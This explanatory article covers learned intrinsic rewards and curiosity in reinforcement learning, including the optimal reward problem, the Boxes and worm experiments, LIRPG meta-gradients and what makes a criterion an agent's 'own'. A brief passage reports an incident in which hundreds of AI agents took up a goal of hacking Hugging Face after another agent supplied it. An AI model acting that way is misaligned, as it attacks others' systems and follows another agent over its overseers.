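# Learned intrinsic rewards and curiosity rules: are they the agent's own criteria?

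## Intrinsic reward, curiosity and the two loops of learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called reward. In most applications a person decides what earns reward, such as winning a game of Go or keeping a robot upright. Researchers often add a second reward for exploring, because a system that explores tends to find more of what earns the first reward. They usually write this "curiosity" rule by hand too. Since about 2009, some researchers have instead used another training process to produce it, which tries out reward rules and favours those that produce good learners. The resulting system has a standard for what is worth seeking that no person wrote down. Whether that standard is the system's own depends partly on how the system is engineered and partly on what "own" means.

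### Agents, rewards and lifetimes

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simulated world called Empty Rooms, a building of several rooms laid out as a grid of squares. One square is the goal, but it looks like all the others, and the agent scores a point only by stepping on it.

The robot's controller is the *agent*, a learning system that interacts with an environment. At each step it observes the current state (here, roughly, which square it occupies), takes an action such as moving left, and receives a reward. Its *policy* is the rule that links states to actions, usually by giving each action a probability. The *policy learner* is the part of the system that chooses actions and changes as rewards come in. In a simple system, the policy learner is the whole agent. At the start its policy is random, so the robot wanders.

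An *episode* is one run at the task, which in Empty Rooms ends when the robot reaches the goal. The *return* is the reward added up over time, normally with a discount so that later rewards count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a one-point goal reached on the tenth step is worth about 0.39 at the start, and one reached on the fortieth step is worth less than 0.02. So a robot that maximises return will learn to take short routes.

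A *lifetime* is one agent's whole training run. In Empty Rooms it lasts 200 episodes, and the goal stays in the same place throughout. Each new lifetime starts with a new, untrained robot and a new goal location. A long search in the first few episodes looks wasteful if reward is added up over each episode separately. Over a lifetime, the same search can gain far more reward than it loses if the robot then walks straight to the goal in the other 190 or so episodes.

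The point the agent gets for reaching the goal is an *extrinsic reward*. It defines the task and expresses what the designer wants. An *intrinsic reward* is a signal separate from the task score, computed for the agent to guide its learning, such as a small bonus for entering a room it has not seen. The terms come from psychology, where they describe why a person does something. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students doing their mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade.

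The psychological distinction does not carry over perfectly. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that learning works the same way whatever the source of the reward signal, and concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation lie on a continuum. A pat on the head comes from outside an animal, but the reward signal it triggers arises in the animal's brain. Curiosity, the standard example of an intrinsic motive, usually needs an outside object. The line is easier to draw for artificial systems, because one can ask whether each reward defines the task or helps the agent learn.

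### Three curiosity rules written by hand

The robot needs help because almost every step gives it no reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that led to reward, so there is nothing to strengthen until the robot reaches the goal by chance. Some video games pose the same problem on a larger scale. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game researchers have long used to test exploration, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic bonus to the extrinsic reward at every step, and researchers have proposed many formulas for this bonus.

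In the simplest formula, the bonus for entering a state depends on the number of times *n* that the agent has been there. It is typically proportional to 1/*n* or 1/√*n*, so a bonus of 1 on the first visit falls to 1/4 or 1/2 on the fourth. Counting doesn't work well when the agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, as with camera images, so researchers instead estimate how familiar a state is from its resemblance to earlier ones.

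A different approach rewards the agent for errors in predicting something about what it observes, since these errors tend to be large in unfamiliar places. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The other trains on what the agent has seen to reproduce that list, and the bonus is the gap between the two outputs. With this bonus alone, and without access to the game score, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

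Predicting the output of a fixed random network avoids what researchers call the noisy-TV problem. If the robot instead earned its bonus for failing to predict what it will see next, and one of the rooms contained a television showing static, the bonus would never run out and the robot might never leave, because static is always unpredictable. The network's output involves no chance, since it depends only on what is in front of the robot.

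*Learning progress*, the last of the three rules, deals with noise more directly by rewarding improvement in prediction. If the robot's prediction error in one room drops from 0.8 to 0.5, it gets a reward of 0.3. In front of the television, the error stays at 0.8 and the robot gets no reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces the rewards for error and for improvement to papers that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, put a version of the improvement rule into a physical robot on a baby's play mat. The robot spent its time first on situations that were easy to learn, then on harder ones, and avoided those where there was nothing to learn. They note that a robot rewarded for unpredictability might keep running into walls, because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

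Each of these formulas is somebody's guess about which experiences will turn out to be useful, and the guess can be wrong. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed one simple environment in which an agent can earn the maximum possible bonus under particular count-based and prediction-error rules, among others, and still explore badly. They measure exploration by how well an agent's history can stand in for what it would have experienced by acting differently. By that measure, some other policy does at least as well in every respect and better in some. They also set out conditions under which the existing rules do work, so the result is a reason not to rely on such rules everywhere, but it doesn't prove that they are useless. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026),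 most methods also multiply the bonus by a fixed weight before adding it to the task reward, and someone has to tune that weight by hand.

### Agents that set their own goals

A curiosity bonus scores experiences as they happen but does not give the robot a goal. A *goal-generating* agent, or *autotelic* agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end"), first picks a goal and then tries to reach it, and it produces its own signal of success. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal for such an agent as a compact description of what to achieve, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For the robot, the description might be "the north-east corner" and the function might return 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else.

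Goal-setting can be divided into three parts. The goal space is the set of possible goals, such as all the squares in the building. The sampling schedule determines how often the agent draws each goal from that space to practise. The *selection criterion* is the standard by which the agent ranks goals as worth pursuing. Common criteria favour goals of middling difficulty, goals unlike those the agent has already reached, or goals on which its performance is changing fastest.

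*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with all three. Its agent is a language model acting in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. The goal space consists of instructions in plain English, each paired with a starting situation. The criterion is learning progress, measured as the change in the agent's estimated chance of success at a goal. A goal whose success rate has gone from 20% to 50% scores 0.3, while one that the agent always or never achieves scores zero. The score is an absolute value, so a goal that the agent has begun to forget also gets a higher score. The schedule picks some goals at random and the rest in proportion to their scores. The random share falls from 100% at the start of training to 20% later on.

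Much of this is learned. The agent trains a part of itself to estimate its own competence, and those estimates carry over to similar goals that it has never practised. In Little-Zoo, this was the only method tested that let the agent master all of a large, changing set of goals. But Gaven and colleagues, not the agent, decided that it should look for progress. In most goal-generating agents, researchers write the selection criterion, and often they also fix the goal space and the test of success. Colas and colleagues still count such a system as autotelic if it selects its own goals, though they regard systems that also learn the other components as more advanced.

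General-purpose language models are a less clear case. People increasingly ask them to decide what to pursue, and they can do this without anyone having written them a formula. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave five models a task in which participants choose which goals to practise. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either exploited the first solution they identified or performed surprisingly poorly, and copies of the same model behaved similarly. If these models have a selection criterion, it presumably came from their training.

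### The inner loop and the outer loop

Training can also produce a criterion on purpose. The method requires two kinds of learning, one nested in the other.

In the *inner loop*, the robot learns in the ordinary way, changing its policy to earn more of whatever reward it is given. The slower *outer loop* changes the reward rule. Roughly, in Empty Rooms, an untrained robot enters the building with an initial reward rule, probably a bad one, and learns from it for a lifetime. The outer loop then measures how many points the robot scored for reaching the real goal, and adjusts the rule in the direction that would have raised that total. The goal is moved, and another untrained robot starts with the adjusted rule. In practice, Zheng and colleagues adjust the rule during each lifetime instead of waiting for its end, but the principle is the same. Each robot's policy is discarded after its lifetime,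 and only the reward rule passes to the next robot.

The outer loop maximises the *outer objective*, which here is the extrinsic reward over a lifetime. The optimal reward problem is to find the rule that maximises this objective. The outer loop produces a *learned reward rule*, which is an intrinsic reward function or curiosity program that nobody wrote by hand.

The two loops can optimize different quantities. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) place a curiosity module between the environment and the policy learner. The module receives the task reward and outputs a substitute, and the policy learner receives and trains on only the substitute. The outer loop searches over programs for the module and scores each one by the task reward that agents using it collect. Alet and colleagues compare this search to evolution, which they suppose gave young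 animals curiosity because exploring early helped them later in life.

The two loops can also run within a single lifetime. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* by Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), an agent contains both a policy and a reward function, and updates both while learning one task. It updates the policy to increase the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards combined, and the reward function to increase the extrinsic reward alone. It therefore matters whether "the agent" means the policy learner, which takes its reward as given, or the *composite agent*, which includes both the policy learner and its reward rule.

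### Four things that "the agent's own" can mean

*Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that it is increasingly useful to describe and predict the behaviour of AI agents in terms of goals. It contrasts this with an old reflex that software cannot have goals because the goal belongs solely to the human operator, a view it considers right for calculators and compilers. That reflex would rule out an agent having its own intrinsic rewards or curiosity rules. The paper's example is an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, after another AI agent had supplied it. The goal did not belong to any human operator. This does not show that it was the agents' own, since *ownership* can mean several things, each with different requirements.

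One is that the criterion is located somewhere inside the agent. Whether it is depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. *Exploring Meta-learned Curiosity Algorithms*, from ICLR Blogposts, explains that the boundary in reinforcement-learning theory is so tight that even a person's muscles can count as part of the environment. In Barto's version, the source of reward is inside the organism but outside the learning agent. Colas and colleagues give the example of AGENT57, a game-playing system that picks a new mixture of intrinsic and extrinsic reward at the start of each episode. Its designers presented the picking mechanism as separate from the agent. If the boundary is redrawn to include that mechanism, AGENT57 becomes an agent that chooses its own goals, without any change to its code.

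Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, defines an internal criterion more exactly. A criterion is endogenous if its definition depends on features of the agent, and exogenous if it could be applied unchanged to any agent. Gershman's candidate for an endogenous criterion is expected prediction error. A visit-count bonus also seems endogenous, since two robots with different histories will get different bonuses for the same square, but a researcher still wrote its formula.

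"Own" can also mean acquired through the agent's own learning. Rats will put up with electric shocks to explore a new space, and Barto reports that psychologists once tried to explain such behaviour as a learned association with food and other basic needs. The explanation failed, in part because children begin to explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn the association. Curiosity therefore seems to be built in, and if a criterion has to be acquired to be one's own, a rat's curiosity may not be the rat's own. A robot that starts its lifetime with a finished reward rule is in a similar position, since the learning that shaped the rule took place in the lifetimes of other robots.

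The word can also mean that the agent endorses the criterion, meaning that it can consider the criterion and stands by it. People often don't endorse what moves them. Someone who cannot stop checking the news may have picked up the habit entirely through their own experience and still wish to be rid of it. Endorsement requires more of an agent than location or learning does, because something in the agent must have been able to reject the criterion.

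In the remaining sense, a criterion might be the agent's own because it serves the agent's purposes and not somebody else's. The outer loop keeps a reward rule because robots that learn from it score well on a measure the designer chose. The same can happen with people, as when a school encourages a pupil's interest in mathematics to improve its exam results. The interest is in the pupil's head, it grew out of the pupil's own lessons, and the pupil may be glad to have it, but the school encouraged it for its own purposes.

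## Why a reward unlike the task score can serve the task better

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that a reward function usually both measures how well the agent has done and guides its learning. One function need not do both. The designer of a chess program may care only about wins, but a win comes at most once a game, so a bonus for taking the opponent's queen can help the program learn.

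### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of the guiding reward into a search problem. A year later Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, stated it more generally. The best, or optimal, reward function is

r∗ = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

In the Empty Rooms example, A is the agent, an untrained robot together with its learning method. R is the set of reward functions the robot could learn from, and r is any one of them. E is an environment, here a building with the goal on a particular square, and P is the probability distribution each new environment comes from. ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for one lifetime of the robot in that building while it learns from r, and h is the history of that lifetime. F is the fitness function, which turns a history into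 one number, such as how often the robot reached the goal. 𝔼 is the average of that number, needed because the building and the robot's moves both involve chance. "Arg max" picks the reward function with the highest average.

The agent trains on r, not directly on F. F is the outer objective, the search through R is the outer loop, and the agent's learning is the inner loop. The word "fitness" comes from biology, where F would be reproductive success and r would be whatever evolution has made rewarding.

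One member of R is the *fitness-based reward*, the conventional choice, which gives the agent its fitness as reward, such as a point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. As long as R includes it, the best function in R, r∗, does at least as well on average. However, r∗ may still do worse in a particular building, and a search that only samples R may miss r∗ altogether. There is also no guarantee that any function in R does *better* than the fitness-based reward, so Singh and colleagues ran experiments to find out.

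### The Boxes experiment

The best known of these takes place on a 6-by-6 grid, where walls with gaps form four rooms. Two of the four corners hold a box each, and the boxes' positions change only between lifetimes. The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, then opens fully and the food escapes, so the agent must eat on the step right after opening it. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats.

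The agent uses *Q-learning*. It keeps a table of estimates of how much future reward will follow each action in each situation, and it corrects them as rewards come in. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions on this agent. Each assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and the state of the boxes.

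They ran the search under two conditions. In the *constant* condition a lifetime lasts 10,000 steps and closed boxes always hold food. In the *step* condition a lifetime lasts 20,000 steps and there is no food at all in the first half, so no reward function can raise fitness above zero before step 10,000. The best reward function beat the best fitness-based one in both conditions. These are the values the search found:

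| Agent | Boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just fed | both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just fed | one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
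| Hungry | one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The fitness-based functions distinguish only between having just eaten and being hungry. Their small penalty for hunger makes the agent explore more, because its estimates start near zero and the penalty makes whatever it has tried look worse than what it hasn't. Fitness-based functions that give zero for hunger did far worse.

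The best functions also assign relatively high rewards to half-open boxes. In the constant condition, a hungry agent gets 0.2 or 0.1 for having just opened a box. In the step condition it gets −0.01, which is still 0.04 more than the −0.05 it gets at nearly every other moment of its life.

The agent's fitness changes only when it eats, not when it opens a box. But an agent rewarded only for eating must happen to take two correct actions in a row, in the right corner, before it has anything to learn from. A reward for opening boxes lets it start learning after the first of these actions. The effect is clearest in the step condition, where the fitness-based reward is −0.01 everywhere for 10,000 steps and so gives the agent no reason to prefer a box to an empty corner. The agent with the best reward spends those steps learning where the boxes are and how to open them. When food appears, it starts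 eating at a nearly steady rate, while the agent with the fitness-based reward still has to learn that boxes matter.

The best reward also led to a better routine. An open box stays open for ten steps on average, which is longer than the average trip between the boxes, so an agent usually does better by going back and forth and eating from both. The fitness-based agent mostly loitered near one box and waited. Some reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but their agents did worse because they often did not stop to eat.

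Singh and colleagues conclude that the search picks up what stays the same across environments (food is in boxes), while the agent learns what varies (where the boxes are). The result supports this, but they built part of it into the set-up. The search found that opening boxes was worth rewarding, but the researchers had already let every candidate function refer to the state of the boxes, so that a function could encourage play. They had also chosen functions that could not refer to the agent's location.

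### A reward for what the agent has not done lately

In the other 2010 experiment, the useful signal comes from the agent's own record of what it has done. The agent, a bird, looks for a worm in a 3 by 3 grid of three corridors. Whenever it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can see it only from the same square. The bird plans with a model it learns from experience, but the model uses only the present observation, so it cannot represent, for example, that the bird has just checked the top corridor and found it empty.

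Each candidate reward function is a weighted sum of two terms, one for having eaten and one for taking an action that the agent has not taken recently from the same square. The second term is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. It is 0 for an immediate repeat, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. The best function weighted this term at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, agents with that function ate about 409 worms on average, compared with about 61 for agents that moved at random and about one for agents with the fitness-based reward. The fitness-based agents got stuck because they kept predicting food where they had found it before.

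So learning from the fitness-based reward, which defined the task, was much worse for *this* agent than having no guidance at all. That doesn't mean the task was badly defined, because 409 worms is a good result by the same measure.

### Why only limited agents gain

Sorg's thesis explains that a reward other than the task score can help when an agent has limits. An agent with no limits takes the best possible actions given everything it has observed. If it pursues the task score, it already achieves the highest score any agent could, so no other reward can improve on it. An agent with limits may fall short of that score, and a different reward can make up some of the difference.

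Sorg tested this by varying how far ahead the agent could plan, in a version of the worm world where the worm is visible and reaching it never requires looking more than eight steps ahead. A better reward helped only when the agent looked more than zero but fewer than eight steps ahead. At zero steps, the agent acted at random whatever the reward was, and at eight or more, it already acted optimally. In some cases, the best reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

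When the worm is hidden, the agent is limited by its memory. Sorg built a comparison agent that remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal, and it ate about 0.115 worms per step. The agent without this memory ate 0.075 with the best reward and almost none with the fitness-based reward. The best reward therefore made up for most of the loss from not remembering.

In Boxes the limit is time. Singh and colleagues note that an agent that lived long enough in an unchanging world could learn the best policy from the simple fitness-based reward. The agent's ignorance is also a limit. Sorg's unlimited agent acts as well as possible given the kinds of world it might be in, so in the step condition it would know that food was coming and practise on its own initiative. A real agent starts without this knowledge, and the reward function supplies some of it.

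Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) make this explanation more exact in *BAMDP Shaping*. They compare an ordinary learner with a *Bayes-optimal* one, which starts with the correct probabilities for the worlds it may meet and takes into account what each action would teach it. The reward that the ordinary learner loses is the sum, over its lifetime, of how far each of its choices falls short of the best one, with later shortfalls discounted. An added reward helps if it steers the learner towards better choices. It can do this by correcting the learner's misjudgement of the value of information, or its wrong initial beliefs about the value of being in a particular place.

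One example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Nine times out of ten the weed is the best food, but sometimes a neighbouring bush is better, and going to look uses energy. Common learning methods leave out the value of what the caterpillar might find out, so a bonus for novelty can correct them. The same theory explains why a bonus for watching static on a noisy television doesn't help. Static gives the agent plenty of information, but none of it helps the agent earn more reward, so its value is zero and there is no error for the bonus to correct.

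### How far the best reward can depart from the task

A cautious designer might allow only bonuses that leave the task's best policy unchanged, such as those used in *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a score φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns γφ(s′) − φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a higher-scoring state and loses by moving back, so going round in circles earns it nothing extra.

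Singh and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive for limited agents. These bonuses lose their influence as the agent learns, so in the step condition a bonus for opening boxes might stop having an effect before the food arrived. In the worm world, the policy that looks best to the forgetful agent gets it stuck, so a helpful reward has to change which policy looks best.

The reward function that serves the designer best can even reverse the designer's own preferences. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1. Worms are easy to get. To catch a fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. An agent that lives for 12,000 to 25,000 steps has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. For those lifetimes, the best reward function made worms very attractive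 and punished eating fish. From 26,000 steps onwards, it did the opposite.

The best reward also depends on the agent that is learning. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, reused a world from the 2009 paper in which an agent must drink to be able to eat. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning agents did with them, then changed how heavily the agents discounted future reward and ranked the functions again. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One function did very poorly with a discount factor of 0.99 and well with 0.8. The result comes from a single small world, but it is consistent with the bounded-agent explanation, since a reward that compensates for one learner's weaknesses may not suit another learner.

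Testing thousands of reward functions is feasible only in worlds this small. Later researchers replaced exhaustive search with gradients taken through the agent's learning, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rewards optimised at two levels as a separate family of methods.

### Is the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic only one of degree?

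Singh and colleagues conclude more broadly from these experiments that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. They call rewards within r "extrinsic" if they bear directly on fitness, such as the reward for eating, and "intrinsic" if they bear on it only distantly, such as the reward for opening boxes. The same search produced both kinds because both made agents fitter. No feature sharply separates them, but they differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness. Even sex is only a predictor of evolutionary success, though a more direct one than childhood play. These experiments are the evidence for the continuum that Barto later defended.

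The argument against a sharp line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward seems sound, but directness does not separate the two very well. In the world that Booth and colleagues reused, drinking adds nothing to fitness, yet the best reward function penalised thirst. The 2009 paper calls this an emergent *extrinsic* reward and the reward for opening boxes an emergent *intrinsic* one. But an agent that opens a full box can eat on the next step, while an agent that drinks still has to walk to the food. Opening a box is clearly the less direct of the two only in the foodless half of the step condition. The labels seem to reflect how people see the behaviour, since they think of water as a need and of boxes as toys.

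Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, holds that extrinsic and intrinsic motivations really do differ. Extrinsic motivations serve to acquire material resources or, in a robot, to accomplish the user's goals, and they bring immediate benefits. Intrinsic motivations serve to acquire knowledge and skills that are useful later. The two also tend to change differently over time. Hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, whereas curiosity about a fact tends to go away for good once one has learned it.

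The worm experiment does not fit the last of these contrasts well. The bird's reward for exploring drops to zero when the bird repeats an action and then builds up again, much as hunger does. Baldassarre allows for exceptions, including motivations that do not measure knowledge and knowledge that the agent forgets. An exception makes sense here because what the bird learns about a corridor soon goes out of date. But the exception suggests that these differences are tendencies, which is compatible with a continuum.

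### What the continuum leaves open

Even if the two kinds of reward differ only in degree, it does not follow that an agent's own criterion differs only in degree from an imposed one. A reward's place on the continuum depends on how the rewarded behaviour relates to F, and the experimenters chose F. If they had counted opened boxes instead of meals, opening a box would have become the most direct behaviour, even for an agent with exactly the same reward function and habits. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) puts an objective such as exploration at the top and treats thirst as a drive that serves it. Ownership is a relation between a criterion and the agent that has it, so relabelling the outer objective should not be enough to change it.

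Psychologists who study human motivation distinguish whether a motive is intrinsic from whether it is the person's own. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, argue that extrinsic motivation can reflect either external control or true self-regulation. Suppose two nurses find dosage charts equally dull. One learns them because a supervisor checks, and the other because they care about not harming patients. Neither is intrinsically motivated, but the second nurse's reason is much more their own. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe how people come to regulate themselves in this way by taking over a rule that began outside them and integrating it with the rest of the self. The behaviour still counts as extrinsically motivated afterwards. The agent in Boxes does nothing like this, because it starts with a fixed reward function that it cannot revise.

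The continuum rules out treating intrinsic rewards as the agent's own and extrinsic ones as the designer's. In the constant condition, the same search produced the 0.7 for eating and the 0.2 for opening a box, and the agent uses both numbers in the same way. The search selected both to serve F, so if that origin makes one reward the agent's own, or an imposition, it does the same for the other. Baldassarre's sharper distinction would not justify the division either, since on that account a robot's intrinsic motivations are also useful to the user, only later.

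Disagreement with the designer is no better as a test of whether an agent's criteria are its own. The agent that avoids fish has a standard contrary to the designer's, but the search selected that standard because an agent with its abilities and that much time would score higher on the designer's measure by leaving the fish alone.

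## Learning the reward by gradient through the agent's own learning

Singh and colleagues could test 54,000 reward functions in Boxes because each was a short list of numbers and simulating an agent's lifetime took little computing. A neural network that turns a video game's screen into a reward can have more than a million adjustable numbers, too many to set well by trying combinations. Researchers train networks of that size with gradients. A gradient shows how much a small increase in each number would raise or lower an objective, so researchers can adjust all the numbers at once to improve the objective.

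The gradient for a reward function is hard to compute because the function affects the task score only indirectly. It changes what the agent learns, which changes what the agent does, which changes the score. A *meta-gradient* is the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the reward function, taken through the agent's own learning updates. In 2010 Sorg and colleagues published a gradient method for agents that plan by looking ahead, but those agents did not learn, so only the reward changed. In 2018 Zheng and colleagues extended the idea to learning agents with an algorithm called LIRPG, short for "learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient".

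### One step of LIRPG

A LIRPG agent has two modules. The policy, with parameters θ, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The intrinsic reward function, with parameters η, gives a number for taking action a in state s. Both start with random parameters. After each stretch of experience, the algorithm updates the policy and then the reward function.

For the policy it uses *policy gradient*, a family of methods that make an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. Let X be the discounted extrinsic reward that followed an action, I the discounted intrinsic reward, and λ a weight that the researcher sets by hand. The policy update is

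θ′ = θ + α (X + λI) × ∂ log π(a|s)/∂θ

The last factor is the direction to move θ to make the action more probable, and the step size α controls how far θ moves. So far this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus.

The reward update starts from the new policy. Let J be the extrinsic reward that this policy can expect to earn. By the chain rule,

∂J/∂η = ∂J/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂η

The first factor is the effect of the new policy's parameters on the task score, and it contains no intrinsic reward. The second is the effect that the reward function had on those parameters through the update just made. Neither the old θ nor X depends on η, so both drop out and leave

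∂θ′/∂η = αλ × ∂I/∂η × ∂ log π(a|s)/∂θ

The algorithm multiplies the two factors and moves η a small step in the resulting direction. In *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020) interpret this intuitively as a search for the intrinsic reward that would have made the policy better at the task after learning from that reward.

Estimating the first factor properly would take a new episode played with the new policy. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old episode and reweight each action by how much more or less probable the new policy makes it.

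### A worked example with two actions

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a *bandit*, a task in which the agent makes one choice and the episode ends. Suppose action 1 earns a task reward of 1 and action 2 earns 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the agent picks action 1 with probability sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start θ is 0, so the agent picks each action half the time. The reward function's only parameters are x₁ and x₂, the intrinsic rewards for the two actions, which both start at 0. The step size and the weight λ are both 1. The real algorithm samples one action at a time, but this example averages over both.

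If p is the probability of action 1, the average combined reward is p(1 + x₁) + (1 − p)x₂. Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 + x₁ − x₂), which is 0.25 here. The policy update therefore gives θ′ = 0.25, which raises the probability of action 1 from 0.5 to about 0.56.

The next step is to find the meta-gradient for the reward. A small increase in x₁ would have raised θ′ by a quarter as much, and the same increase in x₂ would have lowered it by the same amount. The new policy's task score is its probability of choosing action 1, whose slope at θ′ = 0.25 is 0.56 × 0.44, or about 0.246. Multiplying this slope by each reward's effect on θ′ gives a meta-gradient of about +0.062 for x₁ and −0.062 for x₂.

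With an outer step size of 1, these numbers become the new intrinsic rewards. At the next update, the two actions differ by 1.12 in combined reward instead of 1, so the policy moves about 12% further towards action 1 than it would with the task reward alone.

Swapping the task rewards reverses both signs:

| | Task rewards 1 and 0 | Task rewards 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| θ after the policy update | 0.25 | −0.25 |
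| New probability of action 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Effect of θ on the task score | +0.246 | −0.246 |
| Meta-gradient for x₁ | +0.062 | −0.062 |
| Meta-gradient for x₂ | −0.062 | +0.062 |

If both actions earned the same task reward, the meta-gradient would be zero, because only differences in task reward can change the learned reward function. This also limits LIRPG's use for exploration, since an agent that has never earned any task reward has no signal for learning a bonus that would help it find some.

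In the bandit, the learned reward only amplifies the task reward. It can do more in longer episodes, because the agent receives it at every step and it can reward an early move that leads to points much later.

### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues first tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, adding it to advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method. They chose games on which A2C was known to do well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. They trained each agent five times per game, for 50 million steps each time. The agents with learned rewards beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine, on a scale normalised by human scores.

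The comparison somewhat favours LIRPG, because the researchers tried six values of λ and four values of another setting for each game and plotted the best result, while plain A2C kept its default settings. With 24 combinations, some of the smaller gains could be luck. The weight λ also has to be tuned by hand, which a learned reward might have been expected to make unnecessary. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* points out that the right balance between the two rewards may vary across tasks, stages of training and even states.

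A second comparison was with a "live bonus", a small constant reward for every step the agent survives. Many Atari games are shooting games in which success depends mostly on staying alive, so this is a fairly strong baseline. LIRPG still did better on every game except *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*. When the researchers ran trained agents without further learning, the intrinsic reward for most actions varied a good deal over an episode, so the reward function had learned more than a fixed bonus for certain actions.

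The other tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simulated bodies learn to hop, walk or run. Zheng and colleagues made the task reward sparse by giving the agent the accumulated total every 20 steps, and they did not tune the settings for each body. LIRPG performed better than its baseline, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in four of the five environments and worse in the fifth, which used a four-legged body called Ant.

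They also trained some policies on the intrinsic reward alone, using the task reward only to train the reward function. In three of the five environments, these agents did about as well as those trained on both rewards. They did worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A live bonus alone would have failed completely, since nothing in it favours moving forward, so the learned reward must have gained information about forward movement from the task score. Removing the task reward may have been a smaller change than it sounds, though, because the mixed version had already scaled it to a hundredth.

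In these runs, the policy learner's only criterion is a reward that another part of the system supplies. But the agent as a whole still receives the task score each time the task gives one, and uses it to revise that reward. Because this revision continues throughout training, the experiment does not show what the agent would pursue if someone froze the reward and changed the task.

### What a single step leaves out

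LIRPG differentiates through only one policy update, so it ignores any effect a reward given now may have on what the agent learns, say, fifty updates later. Zhang and colleagues derive the full gradient for the two nested loops, which has several terms, and LIRPG keeps only one of them. The terms it drops include one for the influence of earlier updates and others that appear if the policy network takes the reward function's parameters as an input.

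They also tested LIRPG on MuJoCo without the artificial reward delay, where it did not improve final performance and was sometimes unstable. They accept that LIRPG may work best when rewards are sparse, but argue that delaying rewards is a poor test of sparsity. In the delayed version, the agent gets a reward at regular intervals whatever it does, whereas in a truly sparse task it usually gets one only after making major progress. If they are right, the delayed MuJoCo results show that LIRPG can spread a late reward back over the steps that led to it, which is useful but has little to do with curiosity.

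Their own method trains part of the policy network to predict how the policy should respond to a given reward function, and sends the gradient through that prediction instead of through the learning process. It reached better final scores than PPO or LIRPG on the tasks they tried, although it was often behind during the first half of training.

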